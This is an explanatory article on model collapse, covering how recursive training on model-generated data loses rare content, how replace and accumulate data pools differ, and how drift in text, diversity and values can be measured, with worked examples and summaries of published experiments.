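# Model collapse, synthetic data and drift from human distributions

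## Training on a model's own outputs, and three meanings of drift

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generative models trained mostly on things people wrote, including books, news articles, computer code and forum posts. But these models now produce a good deal of text themselves, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models, either because developers collect it by accident from the web or because they generate it on purpose. Over repeated rounds of such training, models can lose the rare parts of what people write and then get worse overall, which researchers call model collapse. It drew wide attention in 2024, when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature*, though researchers later found that keeping the original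 human data in the training pool usually puts a limit on the damage.

How much drift matters depends on how the model changes. It may stop writing the way people do, cover less of the range of what they write, or come to favour things that they do not. These changes can occur separately, and measuring one may reveal little about the others.

### From human text to the next model's training data

The human distribution is every text that people might write, together with the frequency of each. A pancake recipe would be fairly common, and a letter in Cornish about bee diseases very rare. The rare items, which include uncommon facts, styles, languages and opinions, are the distribution's tails. Nobody can write down the whole distribution, so developers work with a large sample from it. In the standard description, given by Xie and Hu (2026) in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*,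 a model's adjustable numbers, written θ, define a probability distribution, and training moves that distribution towards the one behind the data.

A language model does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

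After the words "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model gives most of the probability to "Canberra" and a little to "Sydney", because people sometimes write "Sydney". Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts θ to make that token more likely. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used for this choice. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, so rare continuations appear less often than the model's own probabilities would imply.

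Developers train a modern system in several stages, starting with pretraining, the next-token prediction just described. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text and produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the later stages together as post-training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as examples of helpful replies. Preference optimisation makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer than answers they reject. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the model for a result, such as a correct answer in mathematics or code that runs, without prescribing the text that leads to it.

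Only pretraining directly trains a model to match the human distribution. Fine-tuning trains it to match a smaller dataset, whatever that contains. Preference optimisation trains it to produce the answers people choose when comparing several, which may differ from what they would have written. Rewarding correct results does not by itself train a model to write like a person.

Synthetic data can enter at any of these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term broadly, for artificial information that imitates real data, including the output of simulations. Researchers on model collapse use it more narrowly for data sampled from a generative model, and the narrower sense is the useful one here. Xie and Hu write the resulting loop as a mixture:

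$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$$

Here 𝒟₀ is the human distribution, the second term is the distribution of the current model, and λ is the synthetic share. If λ is 0.3, three texts in ten come from the model. The next model trains on the mixture and produces text, and the process repeats. One round of training and sampling is called a generation. The equation simplifies practice, where developers draw a finite number of samples and often discard many of them before training.

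### Why goals come into it

Concern about drift extends beyond the quality of the prose because of an argument about what artificial agents might pursue. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a system whose sole aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

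This is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice, whether the goal is arbitrary or respects human beings. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues both that highly intelligent agents with arbitrary goals can exist and that people could build them, but he concedes that his arguments for the second claim fall short of proof. He also grants that real teams will use specific methods, which will probably aim at a small range of possible goals. The claim still warns designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

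The main method for building language models begins with human text, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think this affects which goals the models end up with. To continue a story in which a man must choose between helping a friend and protecting his career, a model needs some representation of what the characters believe and want. Pretraining therefore produces a large repertoire of characters. On this view, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, because reusing machinery that already simulates goal-directed people is simpler than constructing a new kind of agent. If that is right, an assistant's goals will resemble those of characters in the training text, which are a much smaller set than the goals the orthogonality thesis permits.

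That is only partly reassuring, because a model could stay close to its sources and still behave badly. Human text is full of ambition, paranoia and resentment, and it includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

Training on human text also ties a model to people more loosely than copying a brain would, because text records what people wrote without copying whatever in them produced it. Bostrom thought a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep the original's motivations, but he warned that even then the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

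Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play at chess and Go in networks that start from random weights and see no human games, so goal-directed behaviour does not require human text. They expect that much more post-training would leave more room for this kind of agency, although they had not found their account less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Another complication is that pretraining data now includes writing about earlier AI systems, so a new model's idea of how an AI assistant behaves comes partly from its predecessors.

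If human text keeps a model's goals recognisable, synthetic data might weaken that effect, because text from models is at best an indirect source of human influence. But a model's output also retains much of the human writing it was trained on, and developers can generate data specifically to teach the values they want. Which outcome occurs depends on what particular training loops do, so reasoning about possible minds cannot settle the question.

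### Measuring the distance from human writing

To say that a model has moved away from people, one needs a measure of distance. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions. With P for the human distribution and Q for the model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This quantity is the logarithm of how many times more likely a text is to come from people than from the model, averaged over what people write. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that people do write. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, which gives heavy weight to texts that the model produces but people hardly ever would.

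Nobody knows the true probability of a piece of human writing, so researchers cannot compute this directly for real language. They usually report test loss instead, the average penalty a model incurs on human text that developers kept out of its training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the quantity behind it as

$$L_t = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f_t(x))\big]$$

where f with the subscript t is the model of generation t, ℓ is the penalty on one text, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the human distribution. For a language model the penalty is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. With that choice, test loss equals KL divergence plus a constant, the unpredictability of human writing itself, and the two rise and fall together.

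Both are averages, so they show little of what happens in the tails. If a fact appears in one human text out of ten thousand and a model becomes a hundred times less likely to produce it, the corresponding term in the KL sum grows by less than 0.0005 (using natural logarithms, as in the figures below), even though the fact has almost disappeared from the model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the overall average from tail risk, which is the same average taken only over rare human texts. Tail risk can get worse while the overall average stays flat.

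Researchers' use of different measures has caused confusion about what model collapse is. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, which they sort into three loose families: test loss on real data gets worse, the distribution loses its original shape, or additional data stop helping as much as they should. If test loss doubles over a few generations and then levels off, a researcher who counts any increase as collapse will report it, while one who counts only unlimited growth will report that the model avoided it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) likewise notes that the field has no general definition. The most common idea comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who described an early stage in which a model loses the tails of the distribution and a late stage in which its output bears little resemblance to the original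 data.

### Text drift, diversity loss and value drift

"Drift" has a similar problem, since the word covers at least three changes. Invented cases with only two possible outputs make the differences exact.

Text drift is growing statistical distance between a model's outputs and human writing. Suppose people write "but" 70% of the time and "however" 30% of the time when either word would do. A model starts with the same proportions but reverses them after several generations, which raises the KL divergence from 0 to about 0.34. Its output is exactly as varied as before, because the two words are still split 70–30, and the change in wording hasn't altered what the model favours or refuses.

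Diversity loss is a narrowing of the outputs, whether or not their average changes. Suppose people end 80% of their letters with "Best wishes" and 20% with "Yours". An early model uses the two equally often, and a later model matches the human 80–20 split. The later model's output is narrower, yet its distance from human writing has fallen from about 0.19 to 0, and again no values are involved. This is possible only because the early model was more varied than people are. Once a model matches the human distribution, any narrowing moves it away, so diversity loss then also causes text drift. Discussions of model collapse usually start with a model that fits human text fairly well, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

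Value drift is a change in what a model favours, refuses or pursues. For example, if people are evenly divided on whether to tell a friend a painful truth, a model might recommend telling in 60% of cases and silence in 40%, and some generations later those percentages might have swapped. The model's most common advice has reversed, but its answers are as varied as before and their KL divergence from the human distribution is still about 0.02. In a real model, such a change could affect only a tiny fraction of the text it might produce, so it would barely change test loss. Detecting it requires asking the model questions about the values themselves.

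### The parts of the loop

Training on model-written data does not by itself cause any of these changes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model's collapse depends on whether a chain of training data connects it to an unstable source. In that analysis, a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources.

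Developers first choose how many texts to draw from a model and at what temperature. A small sample can miss rare items by chance, and a low temperature makes them rarer in every sample. Developers may then discard the old data and train each generation only on the newest outputs (a replace loop), add the outputs to the human data and keep everything (an accumulate loop), or bring in newly collected human data as they go. If a person, an automatic check or a score selects which outputs enter the data pool, the next model learns from a filtered sample. Unlike chance, this filter can push the data in a consistent direction. A new generation may start from random numbers or from an existing model, and an existing model brings tendencies from its earlier training.

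## How repeated self-training loses rare data

In a replace loop, developers discard the old data in every generation, so each model after the first learns about human writing only from its predecessor's output. If one of the synthetic datasets happens to contain no Cornish, the next model has no Cornish to learn from.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this self-training loop unlikely in practice and study it as a worst case. It is also the easiest case to calculate.

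A model's output contains nothing about the world that was not already in the model or its prompts. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines any change in a model's predictions that comes from training on its own output as forgetting. This makes some loss inevitable by definition, but it doesn't specify how much a model loses or what it loses first.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace the losses to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. They consider the main one to be sampling error, which occurs because a finite dataset leaves some things out by chance. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple to represent its data, and functional approximation error occurs when the training procedure fails to find the best model available. Unlimited samples would eliminate only the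 sampling error.

### Losing an item by chance

Suppose that 1% of a model's output is in Cornish and that developers draw 100 texts per generation. Suppose also that each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, so that finite sampling is the only source of error. The chance that none of the 100 texts is in Cornish is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$$

or about 37%. When that happens, the next model gives Cornish zero probability, and so does every model after it.

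In the remaining cases Cornish survives, but often with a different share. The sample contains one Cornish text 37% of the time, two texts 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. Across all cases, the average is still one text in 100, so the sampling isn't biased against rare items. They disappear because their share keeps changing by chance, even after a lucky rise, and can't recover once it reaches zero. The probability that Cornish has vanished is 53% after two generations and about 84% after ten.

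If the loop runs for long enough, Cornish must either vanish or take over completely, since any share in between keeps changing. The average share across many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1%, so Cornish must eventually take over in one repetition out of 100 and disappear in the other 99. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that, in general, an item with an initial share of p₀ ends at zero with probability 1 − p₀.

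Seddik and colleagues extend this to a simplified language model. Each context, meaning the words so far, has its own list of probabilities for the next token, and training sets these equal to the frequencies in the data. In a replace loop, the model always ends up in what they call total collapse, where one token has all the probability. Each token's chance of being that token equals its original probability. If the first model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 95% of the time and "Sydney" 5% of the time, one loop in 20 will end with a model that always answers "Sydney".

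They also calculate how diversity declines on the way. Let S be the expected chance that two tokens drawn independently from the same model are identical, so that 1 − S is the chance that they differ. After m generations with n samples each,

$$1 - S_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{m} (1 - S_0)$$

With 100 samples, diversity measured this way falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

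### The wandering mean and the shrinking spread

Other features of text vary along a scale, such as the length of a letter. Suppose a model represents letter length by a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In each generation, developers draw 100 lengths from the current curve and fit a new curve to them. Writing M for the fitted mean, V for the fitted variance and n for the number of samples, the process is

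$$M_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(M_t,\; \frac{V_t}{n}\right), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The χ² term is a random number that averages n − 1, so the factor multiplying V averages exactly 1.

The new mean is as likely to lie above the old one as below it, but these steps rarely cancel out completely. Across many repetitions, the variance of the mean after t generations is t/100 of the original variance. By generation 100, the mean's standard deviation across repetitions is as large as that of the original letters.

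The variance behaves differently because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. A 10% rise and a 10% fall, in either order, leave 99% of the starting value. These losses accumulate even though the factors average 1. With 100 samples per generation, the typical fitted variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original. Individual runs differ widely, and in roughly a quarter of them the variance would be larger than at the start.

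Eventually the variance goes to zero. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proves this and attributes both the wandering of the mean and the shrinking of the variance solely to the error of estimating a distribution from random data. The size of each step in the mean depends on the current spread, so the mean slows down as the curve narrows. The curve ends up as a sharp spike at a length determined by chance.

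An average over many runs can hide this narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit, even though the variance in any single run almost certainly goes to zero. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, explain how both can be true. They take a case in which the mean is known and only the variance needs fitting. If the original variance is σ², its expected squared error after T generations is

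$$\left[\left(1 + \frac{2}{n}\right)^{T} - 1\right]\sigma^4$$

For 100 samples and 100 generations, that comes to about 6.2σ⁴. A run whose variance has shrunk has a squared error of at most σ⁴, because variance cannot fall below zero. The rest of the average comes from a minority of runs in which the variance has grown very large. Xu and colleagues conclude that average error alone may be a poor guide to collapse, which adds to the disagreement over how to define it.

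### Simple models and biased learning

Shumailov and colleagues illustrate functional expressivity error with the example of fitting a single bell curve to data that form two. The fitted curve puts a lot of probability between the two peaks, where there may be hardly any data. If this were the only error, it would happen just once, because the next generation's data would come from a single bell curve, which another bell curve would fit exactly.

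The damage can continue when combined with other errors. A model that fits the noise in its sample too closely may give high probability to things absent from the human data, and the next model then trains on them as ordinary examples. A more flexible model may represent the human distribution better, but it may also reproduce more of that noise.

Learning errors matter most when they repeat in the same direction. Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of each step and the estimation method determines its direction. Suppose each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 1, using 10,000 samples. Chance moves the mean by about 0.01 in one generation but only about 0.1 over 100 generations, because many of the steps cancel. If the method also overestimates the mean by 0.01 every time,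 it moves the mean by a further 1.0 over those 100 generations.

The letter-length example can show the same effect. The usual unbiased estimate of a variance divides by n − 1, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token training, divides by n. With 100 samples, the maximum likelihood estimate is only 1% smaller, but using it for 100 generations lowers the typical variance from about 36% of the original to about 13%.

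Larger samples can limit the random part of the drift. When only the mean is unknown, a generation of n samples adds 1/n to the variance of the estimated mean. If developers start with n samples and double the number every generation, all the later generations together add only another 1/n. Xu and colleagues show that with unbiased estimation, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number to keep the error bounded. A substantial bias requires even faster growth, and the cost of generating and training on so much data soon becomes a problem.

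A bias can also come from the way people run a model. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Developers usually stop slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise remains. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) show that stopping early is enough to cause drift, even if the model learns perfectly. Fine structure fades before broad features such as the overall mean, so two separate peaks in the distribution may merge.

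In this loop, each generation trains on some fresh human data, so the drift settles at a limit. As the share of fresh data approaches zero, that limit approaches pure Gaussian noise. A model can therefore lose everything specific to its original data without its outputs narrowing to a single point.

Training on generated data does not always cause degradation. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses a mathematical model in which successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. However, the networks are linear and much simpler than any practical language model, and it is not yet known whether the result extends to nonlinear networks.

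### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of human-written Wikipedia text, lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is another way of expressing test loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

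To create the next dataset, they cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned a model on this dataset and repeated the procedure. They ran each experiment five times.

When later generations were trained without any of the original human-written data, the models still learned part of the task, but performance fell by 20 to 28 perplexity points. When a random 10% of the original data went into every generation, the loss was minor. The first setting used five passes through the training data and the second used ten, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

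Later models produced more text that had a high probability under the first model, which was trained on human data. This fits the expected loss of the distribution's tails. But they also produced some text that the first model would hardly ever have generated. In the best-known example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

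Because the models repeated themselves so much, Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was causing the collapse. When they penalised repeated phrases while generating the data, the later models did even worse, and perplexity rose to twice the original.

Unlike the Cornish example, which used pure resampling, the models in this experiment generated text by beam search. This method compares several promising continuations (five in this case) and keeps the most probable one, instead of drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Rare continuations were therefore at a disadvantage in every generation, regardless of chance in sampling. However, every block began with a human prompt, which probably kept the models closer to the original text than a loop without prompts would have.

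Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in three kinds of loop. The fully synthetic loop was a replace loop, the synthetic augmentation loop kept the original human dataset in the training data, and the fresh data loop added new real images in each round. The main experiments used StyleGAN2, which generated images of faces, and a diffusion model, which generated handwritten digits.

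In the fully synthetic loop, the generated images became less realistic and covered less of the variety in the real images. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces became stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. Keeping the original images in the training data slowed the decline but did not stop it over the generations tested. Later work on accumulate loops changes how this result should be interpreted. With enough fresh real images, quality and variety held steady.

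But developers rarely use a generator's raw output. They pick the best images or adjust the generator to stay close to typical ones. Alemohammad and colleagues modelled both practices with a setting λ, where 1 means ordinary sampling and lower values keep the samples nearer the centre of the distribution. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance used for sampling. At a λ of 0.9, ten generations would cut the variance to about 35% of its original value on average, a loss nearly as large as chance alone typically caused over 100 generations in the letter-length example.

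In the image experiments, the lower settings preserved quality but made variety decline faster. The digits stayed legible, but the images of each digit converged towards a single version, which someone inspecting one image at a time would not have noticed.

Linguistic diversity can shrink in a similar way. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran six generations of a replace loop with OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as the one Shumailov and colleagues used. They fine-tuned a new copy of the same base model in each generation, so the generations were linked only by the fine-tuning data. The tasks were summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories.

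"The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity" measured variety in vocabulary, meaning and sentence structure. For meaning, sentences were converted into lists of numbers that represent their content, and the average distance between these was calculated. For structure, diagrams of the grammatical relations between words were compared. Diversity fell consistently over the generations, most of all in tasks that demanded creativity.

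The tasks may differ because the input helps to preserve variety. A news summary has to follow its article, and the articles were human text in every generation. The input constrains a story much less, so more of the story's variety has to come from the model. Like Shumailov and colleagues, Guo and colleagues only fine-tuned models that had already learned from a great deal of human text, and restarting from the base model restored that earlier learning each time. Their results therefore show that the outputs for a task can become less varied even when the underlying model does not deteriorate.

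### Fluent text with wrong facts

Loss of quality may be hard to notice if some abilities decline before others. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Gemma 3 1B IT, a Google chat model with one billion parameters. They fine-tuned it repeatedly on WikiText-2 passages, with synthetic continuations making up 25%, 50% or 100% of the data. After each generation, they tested it on 100 exam questions in each of five subjects, including world religions and US history.

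With 25% synthetic data, the model kept answering in the right format and with high confidence after its accuracy began to fall. One question was about the motives of the Spanish in America. In the fourth generation, the model still chose the correct answer, that they wanted to expand the territory under Spanish control. By the tenth, it answered that they were escaping oppression at home, and gave this answer a probability of 0.98. With 50% synthetic data, the shift to confident errors came earlier. With only synthetic data, the model soon went from confident errors to repetition and gibberish.

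The resampling argument would predict this order. Nearly every sentence gives evidence about grammar, but only a few mention a given fact, so a random sample is much more likely to lose the fact than the grammar. A developer who checks only whether the text reads well could miss the loss. In the fully synthetic condition, the model's perplexity on its own output stayed fairly steady between generations five and ten while that output moved away from human text.

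The prompt also affected how soon the answers failed. In the US history test with 50% synthetic data, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, but lasted until about the eighth when the prompt asked for a short answer. Restricting the training text to passages about world religions slowed the decline in accuracy on that subject about fifteenfold. The comparison covered only that subject, so it doesn't show how the narrower training affected the model's other knowledge.

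These findings call for caution because they come from one small model and the preprint contains two inconsistencies. Its main text and an appendix give opposite definitions of the synthetic share. All three conditions also start from the same unmodified model, so the answers before training should be identical, but they differ on the question about the Spanish. The overall pattern is plausible, but the exact timings deserve little weight.

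### How many generations it takes

Suresh and colleagues calculated how quickly the process runs when sampling error is almost the only error. If a word occurs c times in the original dataset, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

$$1 - e^{-c/k}$$

By this formula, a word that occurs 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurs once in a large dataset, a more exact version of the calculation gives about 2%. The number of generations it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurs. For bell curves, the number of generations it takes to lose the spread is roughly proportional to the number of samples per generation, so with a million samples it would take on the order of a million generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow if training comes close to ideal estimation.

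Seddik and colleagues use similar mathematics but reach a more worrying conclusion. They estimate that total collapse takes between about n and n² generations, and their simulations suggest that it takes close to n. Here n is the number of examples of a single context, which can be small even in an enormous dataset. The word "capital" may appear millions of times while "The capital of Nauru is" appears only a few dozen times, and how long the right answer lasts depends on those few dozen examples.

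That calculation probably exaggerates the danger for real language models, because it treats every context as unrelated to the others. A neural network can learn about Nauru from differently worded sentences, which gives the fact more chances to survive. The effective number of examples therefore lies between the count for one exact phrase and the count for the whole dataset, but neither analysis can determine where.

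Finite sampling also seems too slow to explain the experiments. Guo and colleagues had more than 300,000 training examples for news summaries, and Shumailov and colleagues used tens of thousands of blocks of text, yet both saw damage within ten generations. Resampling alone would hardly have changed the frequency of common words in datasets that large. Errors that repeat in the same direction are a more likely cause, such as beam search's bias toward probable text. The growing cross-hatched pattern in the faces is further evidence of such errors, because random errors would not reinforce the same flaw every time.

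The results are difficult to apply to today's leading models, which are far larger than those in the text experiments, which had between 125 million and one billion parameters. Larger models may learn more accurately, but Shumailov and colleagues' point about flexibility means that their size could also help to preserve noise. The calculations for large numbers of generations also go beyond anything that has happened so far. Even a developer who completed four generations a year would need 25 years to reach 100.

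Models also learn from the output of other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this interaction separately from self-training. In a replace loop, each model learns only from its predecessor, so no other model can reintroduce an item once it is lost.

In the text experiments, Shumailov and colleagues also trained each model on the previous model's output without first applying the checks that developers can use on synthetic data. A simple search for repeated phrases would probably have caught the repetitive text about jackrabbits. But such a check only removes text, so it can't restore a language that has already dropped out of the sample. The language can return only if someone adds new examples of it.

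## What changes when human data are kept

A replace loop discards the original human data, which developers seldom have a reason to do. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers don't delete existing web data after training a model, so synthetic text accumulates alongside older pages. They expect the human share of the total to keep falling but leave open whether it will approach zero. How far models drift then depends on what each generation trains on, and researchers have studied four kinds of data pool.

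Developers can train successive models in a replace loop or in an accumulate loop, where each model trains on the whole pool of human and synthetic data. With a fixed training budget, the pool grows as in an accumulate loop, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. With a constant share of fresh human data, each model trains on a mixture of the newest synthetic data and newly collected human data, and the developers discard everything older.

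### One bell curve, four data pools

The letter-length example shows how differently these pools behave. Suppose the developers know that the standard deviation is 1, so each model estimates only the mean. Every generation brings in 100 letters, and people wrote the first 100. An average of 100 letters typically misses the true mean by 0.1, which corresponds to a variance of 1/100.

In a replace loop, the typical error reaches 1.0 after 100 generations, because each model inherits its predecessor's error in full and adds its own.

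Now suppose the developers keep everything. The first model's mean, M₁, is the average of the 100 human letters. The model then produces 100 letters whose average is M₁ plus a sampling error e₂. The second model trains on all 200 letters, half of which average M₁ and half M₁ + e₂, so its own mean is M₁ + e₂/2. The third model trains on those 200 letters and 100 new ones, so the new sampling error counts for only a third. In general,

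$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \frac{e_t}{t}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(M_t) = \frac{1}{100}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The sum of 1/t² never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the typical error rises from 0.10 to at most 0.13, however long the loop runs. This is true even though only one letter in 100 is human by generation 100.

That stability comes from keeping old data, which in this example does not have to be human. If the developers deleted the human letters after the first generation but kept every synthetic one, the typical error would still level off, at about 0.16.

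With a fixed training budget, each model now trains on 100 letters picked at random from the pool, which adds a second source of random error. An unrepresentative sample fully affects the model trained on it, but only a small part of this error enters the pool, because the model's output is one batch among many. The typical error settles at about 0.17.

With 10 fresh human letters in every 100, the human letters pull each model 10% of the way back to the true mean. The other 90% of the previous error remains, and the new sample adds a variance of 1/100. The variance v stops changing when

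$$v = 0.9^2\, v + \frac{1}{100}$$

which gives about 0.053, or a typical error of 0.23.

| Data pool | Human letters in the 100th training set | Typical error at generation 100 | All-human sample with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 1 letter |
| Accumulate | 100 of 10,000 | 0.13 | about 61 letters |
| Accumulate, training budget of 100 | about 1 of 100 | 0.17 | about 34 letters |
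| 10% fresh human data | 10 of 100 | 0.23 | about 19 letters |

The loop with fresh human data is less accurate than either form of accumulation. By generation 100 its developers have collected 1,090 human letters, compared with only 100 under accumulation, but they discard each letter after using it once. If they kept the fresh letters along with everything else, the error would continue to shrink towards zero, although very slowly.

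### Errors that repeat in the same direction

The π²/6 limit applies to random errors. Errors that repeat in the same direction probably did much of the damage in the replace experiments, and accumulation slows them without stopping them. Suppose every model overestimates the mean by 0.01. After 100 generations of a replace loop, the total is 1.0. In an accumulate loop, each model's bias reaches the pool only in proportion to its share of the data, and the total is

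$$0.01\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.052$$

This sum has no upper limit, but it would take more than 12,000 generations to reach 0.1. With 10% fresh human data, the bias reaches 0.1 much sooner and then stays there, because in each generation the human letters cancel as much bias as the new model adds.

Kernel density estimation, a simple way of modelling data, has a bias of this kind. It places a small bump on every data point, so its samples are slightly more spread out than the data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a finding that when the bumps have a fixed width, the model's loss grows without limit, though too slowly to matter in practice.

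Many biases shrink as the training set grows. Xu and colleagues work through an example in which the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. To control it in a replace loop, developers would have to increase the sample faster than the square of the generation number, to more than 10,000 times its original size by generation 100. In an accumulate loop, the same bias stays within a limit with only 100 new letters per generation, because the growing pool reduces each model's bias and dilutes its output.

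### From linear regression to language models

The π²/6 limit entered the debate through Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, who derived it for linear regression. A linear regression model predicts a number, called the label, from a weighted sum of d inputs. In their version the first model learns from T examples with real labels. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those labels. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n if the new labels replace the old ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out what happens if the labels accumulate:

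$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

At generation 100, the error is 100 times that of the first model under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, which might explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a replace loop in which each model produces as much data as an accumulate loop would have gathered by then. The error in this loop is about 5.2 times the original at generation 100 and continues to grow, roughly with the logarithm of the number of generations. Dataset size accounts for much of the benefit of accumulation over 100 generations, but it doesn't explain why accumulation puts an upper limit on the error.

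In this analysis, only the labels are synthetic and the inputs stay the same in every generation, whereas a language model writes the whole text. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to a wide range of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, which predicts categories. With large samples, all of these models follow the same random process once their parameters are suitably rescaled, so a result for one applies to the others. But Dey and Donoho also assume that the inputs come from a known distribution that the model doesn't have to learn.

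Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 million to about 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a dataset of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the experiment has no human baseline and tests only whether models stay close to their original data. Each generation was trained from scratch on either the newest synthetic stories or all the stories so far.

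The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, had a test loss of 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, the loss was 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Replacing the data but matching the size of the accumulated dataset gave a loss of 2.18. After ten generations of ordinary replacement, the loss was 2.91, so perplexity had risen from about 6 to about 18. The largest model's loss similarly rose from 1.71 to 2.23 under replacement and fell to 1.59 under accumulation by the fourth generation.

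A low sampling temperature made replacement far worse. At a temperature of 0.3, the small model's loss reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, a perplexity of about 19,000. The same temperature did no visible harm under accumulation, where the loss was 1.75 in the fourth generation. The original stories stayed in the training pool, so the model kept training on the less likely wordings that low-temperature sampling leaves out.

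The falling losses are more likely due to extra training than to any benefit from the synthetic stories themselves, since each model went through its dataset once and the accumulated datasets kept growing. In a version with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but going through the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested two kinds of data other than text. They trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional arrangements of drug-like molecules and followed it for eight generations. Under replacement, nearly all the damage came with the first synthetic dataset, while under accumulation the loss stayed roughly constant. They also trained a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it, on CelebA's 200,000 photographs of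 faces. Accumulation slowed the rise in test error considerably but did not stop it. They count this as avoiding collapse, although the curves alone can't show whether the error would eventually level off.

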